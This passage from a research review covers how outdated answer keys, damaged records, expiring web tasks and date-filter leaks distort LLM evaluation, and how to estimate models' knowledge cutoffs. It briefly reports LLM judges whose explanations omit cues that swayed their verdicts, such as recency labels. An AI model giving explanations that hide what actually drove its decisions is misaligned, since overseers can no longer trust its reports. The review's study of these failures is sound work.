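GPT-4o marked almost every reply wrong, including false replies that the key supported and 85.5 per cent of the true replies, which contradicted the key. Of these four judges, only Qwen-2.5-72B clearly favoured the truth over the key, while the small Qwen model passed most replies of both kinds. A judge that rejects a false answer despite a bad key may therefore still fail to accept a correct one, and a single accuracy figure does not separate these two abilities.

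### Does a more capable judge follow the key better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as model capacity increases. Their evidence supports this for models of different sizes within one family. On SciQ with random swaps, accuracy fell by 42 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, 49 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 58 points for the 72-billion-parameter model.

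It does not hold for capability in general. Among OpenAI's successive models, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points, GPT-4.1 lost 41.1 and GPT-5 lost 2.3. GPT-5's largest loss on any dataset, with either kind of swap, was 2.8 points. Training a model to reason before it answers may partly explain this. The ordinary Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while its thinking version lost 13.8. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, the loss fell only from 44.3 points to 40.0, so reasoning seems to help only when the model is strong enough. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest judge in the test. Its results suggest the problem was close to solved for the best judges by then, at least for short factual answers.

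However, when the prompt told GPT-4o, an older model, to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, its loss on the same SciQ test grew from 48.7 points to 66.2. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, named the tiger Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the reply that matched the key as wrong. Telling it to grade by the key alone worked better, but it still lost 34.1 points.

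### From false answers to expired ones

Judges may treat an expired answer, which used to be true, differently from a swapped answer, which never was. The experiment's plausible swaps come closest to expired answers, because their prompt suggested, among other things, naming someone who "held the same title at a different time". FreshQA is the most relevant dataset because many of its answers change.

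On FreshQA with plausible swaps, judges mostly followed the false key. Twelve of the thirteen judges failed between 87 and 99 per cent of the true replies. The other, Llama-3.1-8B, failed 66 per cent, but it was generally lenient and passed 31 per cent of false replies even with the correct key. GPT-4o failed 99 per cent of the true replies and passed 80 per cent of the false ones. If it treated expired answers the same way, it would fail an up-to-date model on almost every question whose answer had changed, and pass an outdated model on about 80 per cent of them.

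Judges also followed the key more closely on facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues grouped the FreshQA questions by how fast their answers change and found the smallest loss of accuracy on the fast-changing ones. They suggest that models' knowledge of such facts is weaker, so they follow the key more readily. Swapping in a famous person's name caused larger losses than swapping in an obscure one, which fits that explanation. If it is right, judges are least likely to depart from the key on the questions whose reference answers go out of date soonest.

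The experiment discarded every false answer that a judge treated as correct. It therefore leaves out the common case in which a judge is about as old as the key and will often treat the expired answer as correct. Lee and colleagues separately tested a similar case by replacing the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, and accuracy was almost the same as with the original key. An old judge paired with an old key would therefore probably mark a current answer wrong without any sign of conflict.

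The opposite risk, that an old judge rejects a newly updated key, looks smaller. GPT-4o's own answers differed from the real August 2025 FreshQA key on 200 of the 452 questions, but it marked wrong only about 14 of the replies that matched the key. Even if all 14 were among those 200, it accepted the key 93 per cent of the time when its own answer differed. Some of its differing answers must have been low-confidence guesses, so the rate may be lower on questions that the judge answers with high confidence.

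### Giving the judge fresh evidence

An evaluator can also give the judge recent evidence, so that it does not have to rely only on an old key or its own memory. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined 26 replies that were marked wrong against the key in an existing dataset but that human annotators judged correct. Judges that saw only the key gave these replies average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that received retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Many of the keys were incomplete rather than outdated, but at least one correct reply scored 0 because its references were out of date.

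The grading method FactForm first checks whether the reply matches the answer key. If it does not, the judge consults a short note compiled from Wikipedia. The program that searches for facts receives only the question, so the reply cannot influence the evidence. On 384 new replies with human labels, FactForm's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that used the key alone.

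When the key has expired, this removes the penalty for up-to-date models but not the reward for outdated ones. A current answer doesn't match the key, so the judge consults the note and can pass it. An outdated answer matches the key and gets full marks without the judge consulting the note, unless the judge notices the error from its own knowledge. FactForm would then pass both "India" and "China", so evaluators with an old key should also check the replies that match it.

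### Checking whether a document is still in force

A language model grading answers in law or engineering often has to decide whether a cited document was still valid on the date in question. It may receive an amendment record, which lists which document replaced which and when. A missing entry, like an expired one, makes a replaced document appear current.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this question with internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards as numbered documents called RFCs, and an official index records which RFC replaced which. For example, RFC 6312 on mobile networks appeared in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. From 48 such replacements, Shah and colleagues built questions of the form "As of date D, which document specifies T?" and wrote answers for a language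 model judge to check. For each replacement, they wrote one wrong answer and two correct ones, and added a third correct answer about a different standard.

| Answer to check | Correct? | Judge that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault: cites the old RFC for a date after its replacement | No | One that misses replacements |
| Control: cites the new RFC for the same date | Yes | One that objects to everything |
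| Date control: cites the old RFC for a date before the new one existed | Yes | One that objects to old documents whatever the date |
| Decoy: cites an older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | Yes | One that objects whenever a similar, newer document exists |

The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

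The matched answers exposed a problem in a pilot run. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls because it objected to old documents without comparing dates. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5. The four judges in the main study passed nearly all the date controls.

With a complete and correct record, these judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all of them, so this result is little evidence of the judges' ability. Shah and colleagues then removed half the links at random, so the record listed 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults the judges caught and how many of the 48 decoys they wrongly flagged.

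| Judge | Caught of 24: texts only | With damaged record | With record and warning | False alarms of 48: texts only | With damaged record | With record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record. The same happened when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half of the links, although 12 of the 24 gaps were the same in both draws. Changing the line from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" recovered few of the lost catches. With the new wording, Gemini caught 6 of 24 and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

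Almost all the missed faults drew no comment from the judge, partly because the reply format gave it no way to report that the record and the texts disagreed. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Judges' explanations also omit other cues that affect their decisions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges preferred answers labelled as recent but seldom mentioned the label.

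### What a warning recovers and what it costs

Warning the judge that the record omitted some replacements brought Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude back to within one catch of their results from the texts alone. Labelling the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger had a similar effect on these three, though Gemini recovered only to 18 catches. Both had only a weak effect on Gemma. Claude's recovery, from 9 catches to 17, was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

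False alarms on the decoys returned along with the catches. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed the record against the texts case by case would have had little reason to change those verdicts. It seems that the judges switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts. Their verdicts from the texts also leaned on how similar two documents looked. With the texts alone, every decoy they flagged had almost the same title as its newer neighbour, and Gemma caught only 2 of 15 replacements whose titles had changed. (A few false alarms are arguable, since some updates introduced a new version of a protocol, which a reader might prefer to cite.)

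Whether the warning is worth adding depends on the collection. With it, Gemini caught 21 more of the 24 gaps (0.875 per gap) but raised 6 more false alarms on the 48 decoys (0.125 per decoy), which are documents that a later one has updated but not replaced. If a missed replacement and a false alarm are equally bad, the warning does more good than harm for Gemini when the collection has more than one gap for every seven decoys. For GPT-5.5, the threshold is one gap for every 3.5 decoys. A nearly complete collection with many partial updates could therefore work better without the warning.

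### Why judges override some references and trust others

Lee and colleagues found that judges overrode a supplied answer, while Shah and colleagues found that judges deferred to a supplied record. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the random swaps, which often made the supplied answer absurd. When the swaps were plausible, on FreshQA, most judges followed the false answer. A record that lists an old internet standard as in force is as believable as those plausible swaps.

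The judges' knowledge also differed by subject. Models know school science well, and SciQ produced the largest losses of accuracy. They know much less about which RFC replaced which. In the pilot, Gemini correctly identified the replacement for 11 of 24 faults when it saw only the citation. Lee and colleagues' results on obscure names and fast-changing facts would predict deference here. But the judges in the RFC test were also given both documents, and all but Gemma could usually infer the replacement from those. Weak memory alone does not explain why they stopped inferring it once the record was present.

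The tasks also differed. Lee and colleagues told the judge to grade by the key, so following a false key was correct. Shah and colleagues asked whether an answer was valid on a given date, with the record as one piece of evidence, so following a false entry was an error. A judge that readily accepts any reference would do well on the first test and badly on the second. That matches GPT-5's results on the first and GPT-5.5's on the second, but no model took both tests, so the difference could also come from the models.

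How well warnings work is also unclear. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany, Mercep and colleagues (2026) gave judges a text's earlier scores. According to Shah and colleagues, the judges' scores moved towards the earlier ones, and telling the judges to disregard them did not remove the effect. The warning about the amendment record may have worked better because it named a specific defect and the judge could check the documents. A judge grading against an outdated answer key usually has only its memory to check against.

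Lee and colleagues swapped in false answers, and Shah and colleagues removed links from a correct record, so neither study tested a reference that had gone out of date by itself. Neither study told a judge how old its reference was. FreshQA comes in dated versions, so an evaluator could address both limitations by having the same judge grade the same replies against an old version and a recent one, with and without the reference's date in the prompt. Comparing judges with training cutoffs before and after each answer changed would show how much the cutoff matters.

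## What changes when the tested system can search the live web?

A system with a search tool answers from web pages as they stand on the day of the test, while the answer key was written earlier. A system that always finds the current answer therefore loses a point on every item whose answer has changed. Websites also change in ways unrelated to the key. A task can become impossible because a shop drops a product, a site starts blocking automated visitors, or a booking date passes. Because websites keep changing between runs, the same system can get different scores in different months.

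### Tasks that stopped working

Web agents are systems in which a language model operates a browser by clicking, scrolling and typing. Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks for web agents, pairs each task with a recording of the steps a person took on a real website. Less than two years after its release, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked a random 650 of its tasks and found that 47 per cent were invalid or had outdated recordings. The share of tasks that had become impossible is probably lower, because an agent can still do a task after a site moves a button, even though the recording is then wrong. According to *WebForge* (2026), *WebCanvas* (2024) had earlier found that 12 per cent of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. *WebCanvas* also tracked its own offshoot of Mind2Web for three months, during which 7 tasks expired and the recordings of 11 more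 changed.

Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They kept 167 of the old tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from the WebCanvas set and wrote 75 new ones. People or an LLM judge decide from screenshots whether the agent did what the task asked, so an agent cannot lose a point for contradicting an old answer. The agent still fails if the site has changed too much. The team promised that when a task stops working, they will replace it with one of similar difficulty.

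WebVoyager, a popular set of 643 tasks on 15 websites, has not been maintained this way. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues read every task for *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) and found more than 75 with fixed dates, such as a hotel search in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024. Developers who still used the benchmark each repaired it differently.

| System | What its developers did to the 643 tasks | Reported success |
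|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | Kept all, moved dates by eight months | 73.2% |
| Convergence | Removed 3 | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | Removed 8, reworded others | 85.8% |
| OpenAI Operator | Removed an unstated number | 87% |
| Browser Use | Removed 55 as "impossible" | 89% |

Browser Use's 89 per cent is about 523 of 588 tasks. If it had also been tested on the 55 tasks its developers removed and failed them all, it would have scored 81 per cent on the full set and ranked fourth at best in this table, instead of first. Akkil and colleagues judged that many of the 55 were merely difficult. They also found that Skyvern's rewording made some tasks easier, for example by lowering the required rating for a recipe from 5 stars to 4.5.

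*Back to Basics* (2026) measured how removing 107 of 643 tasks changed one agent's score, which rose from 60.3 to 69.2 per cent. Of the removed tasks, 48 came from an existing list of impossible tasks, 43 were on a dictionary site that blocked the researchers' browser, and 16 had outdated wording. The judge had nevertheless passed the agent on 17 of them, so either some were still possible or the judge was too lenient.

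Moving the dates forward can also change the task. One WebVoyager task asks for a hotel near the Louvre for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", which ran from Sunday to Tuesday. *Back to Basics* moved the dates of 64 travel tasks forward by three years, and the same shift would make these dates Wednesday to Friday. Dates far in the future also take more clicks to reach in a calendar than dates next month. Akkil and colleagues keep the dates equally far ahead by calculating them on the day of the test. The start date in their Bali search is always 20 days after the test, though it can fall on any day of the week. On their revised benchmark, Operator succeeded on 68.6 per cent of tasks, compared with the 87 per cent that OpenAI had reported. They had also replaced easy tasks and required the agent to stay on the named website, so the 18-point drop does not measure the effect of expiry alone.

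WebArena's websites don't change, because evaluators run its shops and forums on their own computers, but the benchmark still has faults. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 tasks that three different agents had all failed and found annotation or grading mistakes in about 134 of them. *WebArena Verified* later audited all 812 tasks, and its repairs reduced the number of runs wrongly marked as failures by about 11 per cent for the one agent it tested. Parts of a self-hosted benchmark can also become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) reports that 23 tasks were unusable because the copy of Wikipedia they need could not be downloaded.

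### Questions that stop testing search

BrowseComp (2025) consists of 1,266 questions about obscure facts, written to require a long search but only a short answer. *Bathys* (2026) found mistakes in its answer key, mainly misspelt names and a question with two valid answers (the key has Rishi Kapoor, but Matthew Modine also fits). The main effect of BrowseComp's age is that models can answer some questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that, without the search tool, MiniMax M2.5 could still answer 44.5 per cent of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The answers in the key are still true, but a model that remembers them needs search only to confirm them, if at all.

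A live search can also turn up the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three increasing degrees of this: a search result whose URL reveals the benchmark's name, a page that gives away the question's context, and a page that states the answer.

LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before its construction. No tested model got 2 per cent of them right without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Both sets took people about the same effort, which suggests that the new questions are harder for models because the answers are new to them. The questions will lose this novelty as later models train on pages from those 90 days.

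### The same answers, judged a month later

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an agent's finished work goes out of date. Its 77 tasks are everyday requests, such as finding a flat to rent under a certain price, and have no reference answers. A judge model opens the pages the agent cited and checks whether they support its claims. The judge graded one saved set of outputs three times, and the mean score fell from 68.98 per cent at first to 63.01 after 20 days and 61.42 after 30.

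The outputs had not changed, and repeated grading of one run on unchanged evidence varied by less than a point, so changes to the web must account for most of the decline. Some of the decline may come from pages that had become unreachable, because the judge could no longer use them to confirm claims that may still be true. When Huang and colleagues did new runs of three agents 30 days apart and judged each run promptly, the scores showed no systematic decline and the ranking stayed the same. Evaluators can therefore compare systems on the live web if they run and judge them at the same time. A company that graded a rival's month-old outputs alongside its own new ones would gain an advantage of about 7.6 points.

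Temporary faults are often hard to tell from permanent ones. When *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) replayed recorded calls to online tools without a model, 938 calls returned usable results, but another 320 failed for unidentified reasons. An evaluator who deletes every task that fails once will delete some that would have worked later. When a page still works but its content has changed, a record of what the agent saw helps evaluators judge its answer. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) found that some reference answers in a live-web benchmark no longer matched the sites, and that only the agent's recorded steps and final screen could show whether its answer had been right.

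### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the BrowseComp questions but replaces the live web with a fixed collection of pages. The team gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that support every clue. It produced nothing usable for 124 questions, and for another 137 at least one cited page could not be downloaded. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages were enough to answer each question and searching for more where they were not. This left 830 of the original 1,266 questions. To make the search difficult, the team split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages Google returned for them. The collection has 100,195 documents.

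Every system now searches the same pages, so researchers can change one component and attribute the difference to it. GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of the questions correctly with BM25, a search method that matches words, and 70.1 per cent with a newer method that compares meanings. On the live web, some of that 14-point gain might have come from changes in the pages or the search engine. Researchers can also remove documents from a fixed collection, which they cannot do on the web. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from this collection and let six models search the rest. They answered an average of 6.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 26.1 per cent without search. Irrelevant pages apparently drew them away from answers they could have given from memory.

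The collection no longer tests whether a system can find a good source among billions of pages, operate an interactive site or notice that a page is out of date. The surviving questions may also be easier than those that were dropped, because each needed evidence that o3 could find and a program could download. Freezing the benchmark also preserves its mistakes. *FineVerify* (2026) confirmed errors in 10 of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, but its reviewers looked only at questions that a program had flagged, so there may be more.

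A fixed collection may not have a single snapshot date either, because pages downloaded in the same week may describe the world as it was in 2009 or a few days earlier. BrowseComp-Wikipedia, one of the benchmarks used in *CORE* (2026), has a clearer date because its 232 questions run against the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2023.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to BrowseComp-Plus, addresses the small size of the earlier collection. It uses ClimbMix, 553 million documents that its makers had assembled for training language models, without these questions in mind. AI agents split each question into separate facts and looked for a document supporting each one. Other agents then searched for rival answers, and a person reviewed the result. Only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions passed, some with changed wording. Questions from three other benchmarks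 bring the total to 423.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also report what each model can answer without searching. On the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0 per cent with search and 52.5 per cent without. On 204 questions from HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, it scored 94.6 per cent with search and 89.7 per cent without. The HotpotQA score with search is higher, but it is much weaker evidence of the model's ability to search.

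### When the system can look up what happened next

Forecasting tests have the opposite problem, because the system may find information that is too new. Researchers would have to wait months to score predictions about future events, so they often use backtesting, in which a system answers questions about past events using only information from before a chosen date. They usually enforce that date with a search engine's date filter.

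*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of date-limited searches returning later information. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Pages often keep their original date after updates, and old articles pick up new sidebars and comments.

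The order of search results can reveal later events even when every page is old. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently listed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues infer that today's ranking methods reflect later knowledge, though they can't prove it from the outside. They suggest ranking by simple word statistics or with an older model, and accept that this may find much less. GPT-5 lost 14 points on BrowseComp-Plus with BM25, which ranks by word statistics, and this gives some idea of how much performance could drop.

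The choice of questions can also reveal an outcome, and no search filter can prevent this. Suppose a test in 2025 includes a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be no. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one earlier forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way.

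El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often search engines' date filters fail. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, searched for pages from before each question opened, and had a language model rate what the pages revealed.

| | Google (393 questions) | DuckDuckGo (389 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
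| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, whose editors had kept adding launches until 2023. For a question about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, it let through a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war. About 46 per cent of pages had later information for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, but 27 per cent did for 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change. A backtest that uses live search should therefore leak more each time someone repeats it.

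To see how much this helps a forecaster, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. On 93 yes/no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with documents free of later information, and 0.108 with documents that contained the answer or strong clues to it. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the improvement in an ordinary backtest would be smaller. The documents free of later information hardly helped, but a researcher who saw only the combined result could easily have credited the model with using evidence skilfully.

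A second filter that reads the pages removes most of the leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 (1.37 per cent) of 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter still stated a later fact. If leaks were spread evenly, a system that reads 20 results per question would encounter at least one leak on about 24 per cent of questions. In practice, leaks probably cluster on a few topics, and many will be irrelevant to the question.

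Having the system search an archive is more reliable. *FutureSim* (2026) gives its agents 7.36 million dated news articles, hides those published after the simulated day and switches off web search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared archive search with live search, using a model to screen the live results. Live search improved no model's score by more than 1.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from the additional legitimate evidence live search offers, so leaks seem to have helped little after careful screening.

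### One question under three kinds of search

In September 2024 an evaluator writes the question "Who is the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize?" and records the answer as Narges Mohammadi, who won in 2023. The evaluator also writes a forecasting question, "Who will win the 2024 prize?", and records its answer, Nihon Hidankyo, after the October announcement. Someone runs both questions in July 2026, when the latest winner is María Corina Machado.

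| Search available in July 2026 | Latest winner (key: Mohammadi) | Winner in 2024 (key: Nihon Hidankyo) |
|---|---|---|
| Live web | Finds Machado, loses the point | Looks up the answer, gets the point |
| Web limited to before October 2024 | Gets the point, unless a later page slips through | Has to forecast, unless a later page slips through |
| Archive that ends in September 2024 | Gets the point | Has to forecast |

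With live search, the first score measures agreement with the world of September 2024, so the systems best at finding current information score lowest. Adding "as of September 2024" to the question makes the answer key correct again. The score then measures whether a system can reconstruct a past fact from present-day pages, a useful skill when, for instance, a lawyer needs the law of an earlier date. The second score measures only whether the system can look up a well-known fact.

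With date-limited search, both scores depend partly on how well the filter works. If a page that mentions the 2024 prize gets through, the system may name Nihon Hidankyo as the latest winner, which lowers its research score because the answer doesn't match the key. The same page can raise its forecasting score by revealing the answer to the forecasting question.

With the archive, the first score measures how well a system searches and reads a given set of documents, and anyone can repeat the test in 2030. This score does not show whether the system could find the current winner. The second score measures forecasting only if the model's training data end before October 2024. A model trained in 2026 can name Nihon Hidankyo from memory, even if the archive omits it.

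## How up to date is a model's own knowledge?

A model's stated cutoff is a poor guide to how current its knowledge is. People keep writing about an event for years, so a training set that ends in June contains relatively little about May. Old web pages also stay online after the facts change, and other sites copy them, so the training set may contain the newest version of a page once and older versions many times.

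### Stated and effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff". A model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, is the date of the version it matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly, and looked for the month with the lowest average.

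RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched the mid-2019 versions of its articles. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Its 2023 collections still contain versions of articles from as early as 2016.

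Developers try to remove duplicates before training, but their programs missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. One dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org but still included Wikipedia text from other sites. Models trained on another dataset, the Pile, matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia because its builders had deliberately included that copy three times. One of these models had an earlier effective cutoff when trained without the repeats.

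Perplexity measures how well a model fits the wording, so a model can fit the 2019 text of an article best and still have learned the 2023 facts from other sources. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the perplexity method with a test based on grammar. Models were given the phrase "In 2021 there", with the year varied, and the test recorded the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely to follow than a past one.

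For Llama 3.1-8B, whose training data end in December 2023, the grammar test gave 2022 and the perplexity method gave May 2019. Across 13 models, the grammar test missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average and the perplexity method by 2.71. Both results can be right, since a model can be trained on text from 2023 and still predict the 2019 versions of most Wikipedia articles best. Van Adrichem and colleagues, however, count the perplexity method's larger gap as error.

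### Testing models on dated facts

Another way to find where a model's knowledge ends is to ask it about facts that became public in a known month. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts level, falls and levels off again.

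| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |

When the two dates match, the model already knew little about the stated month. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. The two GPT models apparently knew some facts from after their stated dates, though the estimate for Sol varied between March and June depending on the sample of questions.

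A model may know little even about events from before its accuracy declines. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 37 per cent of the January 2025 questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. If it guessed whenever it did not know, it knew about 16 per cent of that month's facts. Accuracy before the decline can be much higher for better-known figures. GPT-5.6 Sol was asked for large US companies' quarterly earnings per share, and its answers were close enough 87 per cent of the time for results published before its accuracy declined and 31 per cent for those published afterwards.

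Developers mean different things by "cutoff". According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic says Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to February 2025, though its training data runs to July 2025. Google gives a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but January 2025 for some subjects.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden falls in their scores. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 when the questions reached events of February 2023, and to 0.05 when they reached December 2024, just before its stated cutoff of January 2025. Caution may explain part of the first fall, because the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 29 to 47 per cent.

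Asking a model for its own cutoff doesn't help much. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but its test score fell in September 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues list its official cutoff as July 2024. Grok-4 gave a date a year earlier than both its developer's stated cutoff and the test result. Researchers who need the latest possible date for a model's knowledge should use its release date, as Paleka and colleagues advise, and check that nobody has since added newer information to its instructions.

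### Medical advice that has changed

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on recommendations that medical societies had revised. Their TempoMed-Bench has 721 questions, each built from two versions of the same guideline. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 per cent of the time and the outdated one 15 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the current one 55 per cent of the time and the outdated one 25 per cent.

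Accuracy declined steadily as guidelines became more recent, without a sudden drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. Guideline revisions also tend to follow published trials, so a model trained before a revision may already favour the new recommendation. Most models show a clearer fall on FinCutBench, perhaps because its questions rely on facts that were hard to infer before the month in question.

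Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to ask what the earlier guideline had recommended. Accuracy on these questions was 25 to 54 per cent of accuracy on current guidance, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that training may make models forget older advice.

GPT-5's results point to a second cause. The model evidently knew some of the older guidance but often gave the newer advice anyway. In this comparison it scored 79.7 per cent on current guidance and 37.7 per cent on historical guidance. The first figure is higher than the 71 per cent above, apparently because it leaves out unusable replies and "I don't know". With those replies left out, GPT-5 gave the outdated recommendation 17 per cent of the time when asked for the current one. If the historical score leaves out the same replies, naming the earlier year roughly doubled how often it gave the older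 answer.

Search tools changed the scores by -3 to +14 points, with GPT-5 at both extremes. With the ToolUniverse toolkit, GPT-5 gained 14.1 points on historical questions and 5.6 on current ones. With Biomni, a biomedical agent, it gained 5.9 on historical questions and lost 3.2 on current ones. Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the system found the right guideline but also retrieved other pages that may have conflicted with it.

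In a stricter test, models were asked whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation under the guidance of each year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, both answers would switch in the year of the revision. GPT-5's did so for 3.6 per cent of the guideline pairs, which appears to be 2 out of 55. But each pair involves 54 yes/no answers. If one wrong answer is enough to fail a pair, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 6 per cent of the pairs.

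In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on 512 questions whose verdict had changed in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence and updates its conclusions. In 2011, for example, Cochrane's reviewers found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help. Asked to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", the models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 per cent of the time.

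That result is weaker than it sounds, because random guessing among three verdicts would give the outdated one 33 per cent of the time. Two models, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, also scored better against the latest verdicts than against the old ones. But that comparison partly reflects how readily the models answer "supported", which is the latest verdict for 43 per cent of the questions and the outdated verdict for only 30 per cent. A model that gives this answer too often will look up to date.

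The study's better evidence comes from its full set of 16,501 questions. The average score across five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran to 2023. Vladika and colleagues also counted how often each review's title appears in OLMo 2's public training data, and the count fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. This fits the idea that models learn older findings better because those findings appear more often in their training data, although the questions based on newer reviews may also be harder.

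Coverage differs by subject outside medicine too. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models who held a position, or which team an athlete played for, on a past date or during a past period. The best model, GPT-4o, missed 28 per cent of the single-date questions and 24 per cent of the period questions. On the period questions, the average score was about 80 per cent for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for organisations. A model that reliably names a country's president may therefore be a poor source on who chairs a charity, even for years well before its cutoff.

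### When a model knows both answers

A model that gives an outdated answer may never have learned the new one, or it may have learned both and still give the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to separate the two cases. They used 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new chief executive or head of state, from the database Wikidata to test four small base models, which haven't had the later training that makes models follow instructions.

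Let $q$ be a question without a date, such as "Who is the chairperson of X?", and $q_t$ the same question asked as of a date when the newer answer was true. The score $s(a, x)$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model assigns to answer $a$ after prompt $x$. A case counts as a conflict between stored facts if

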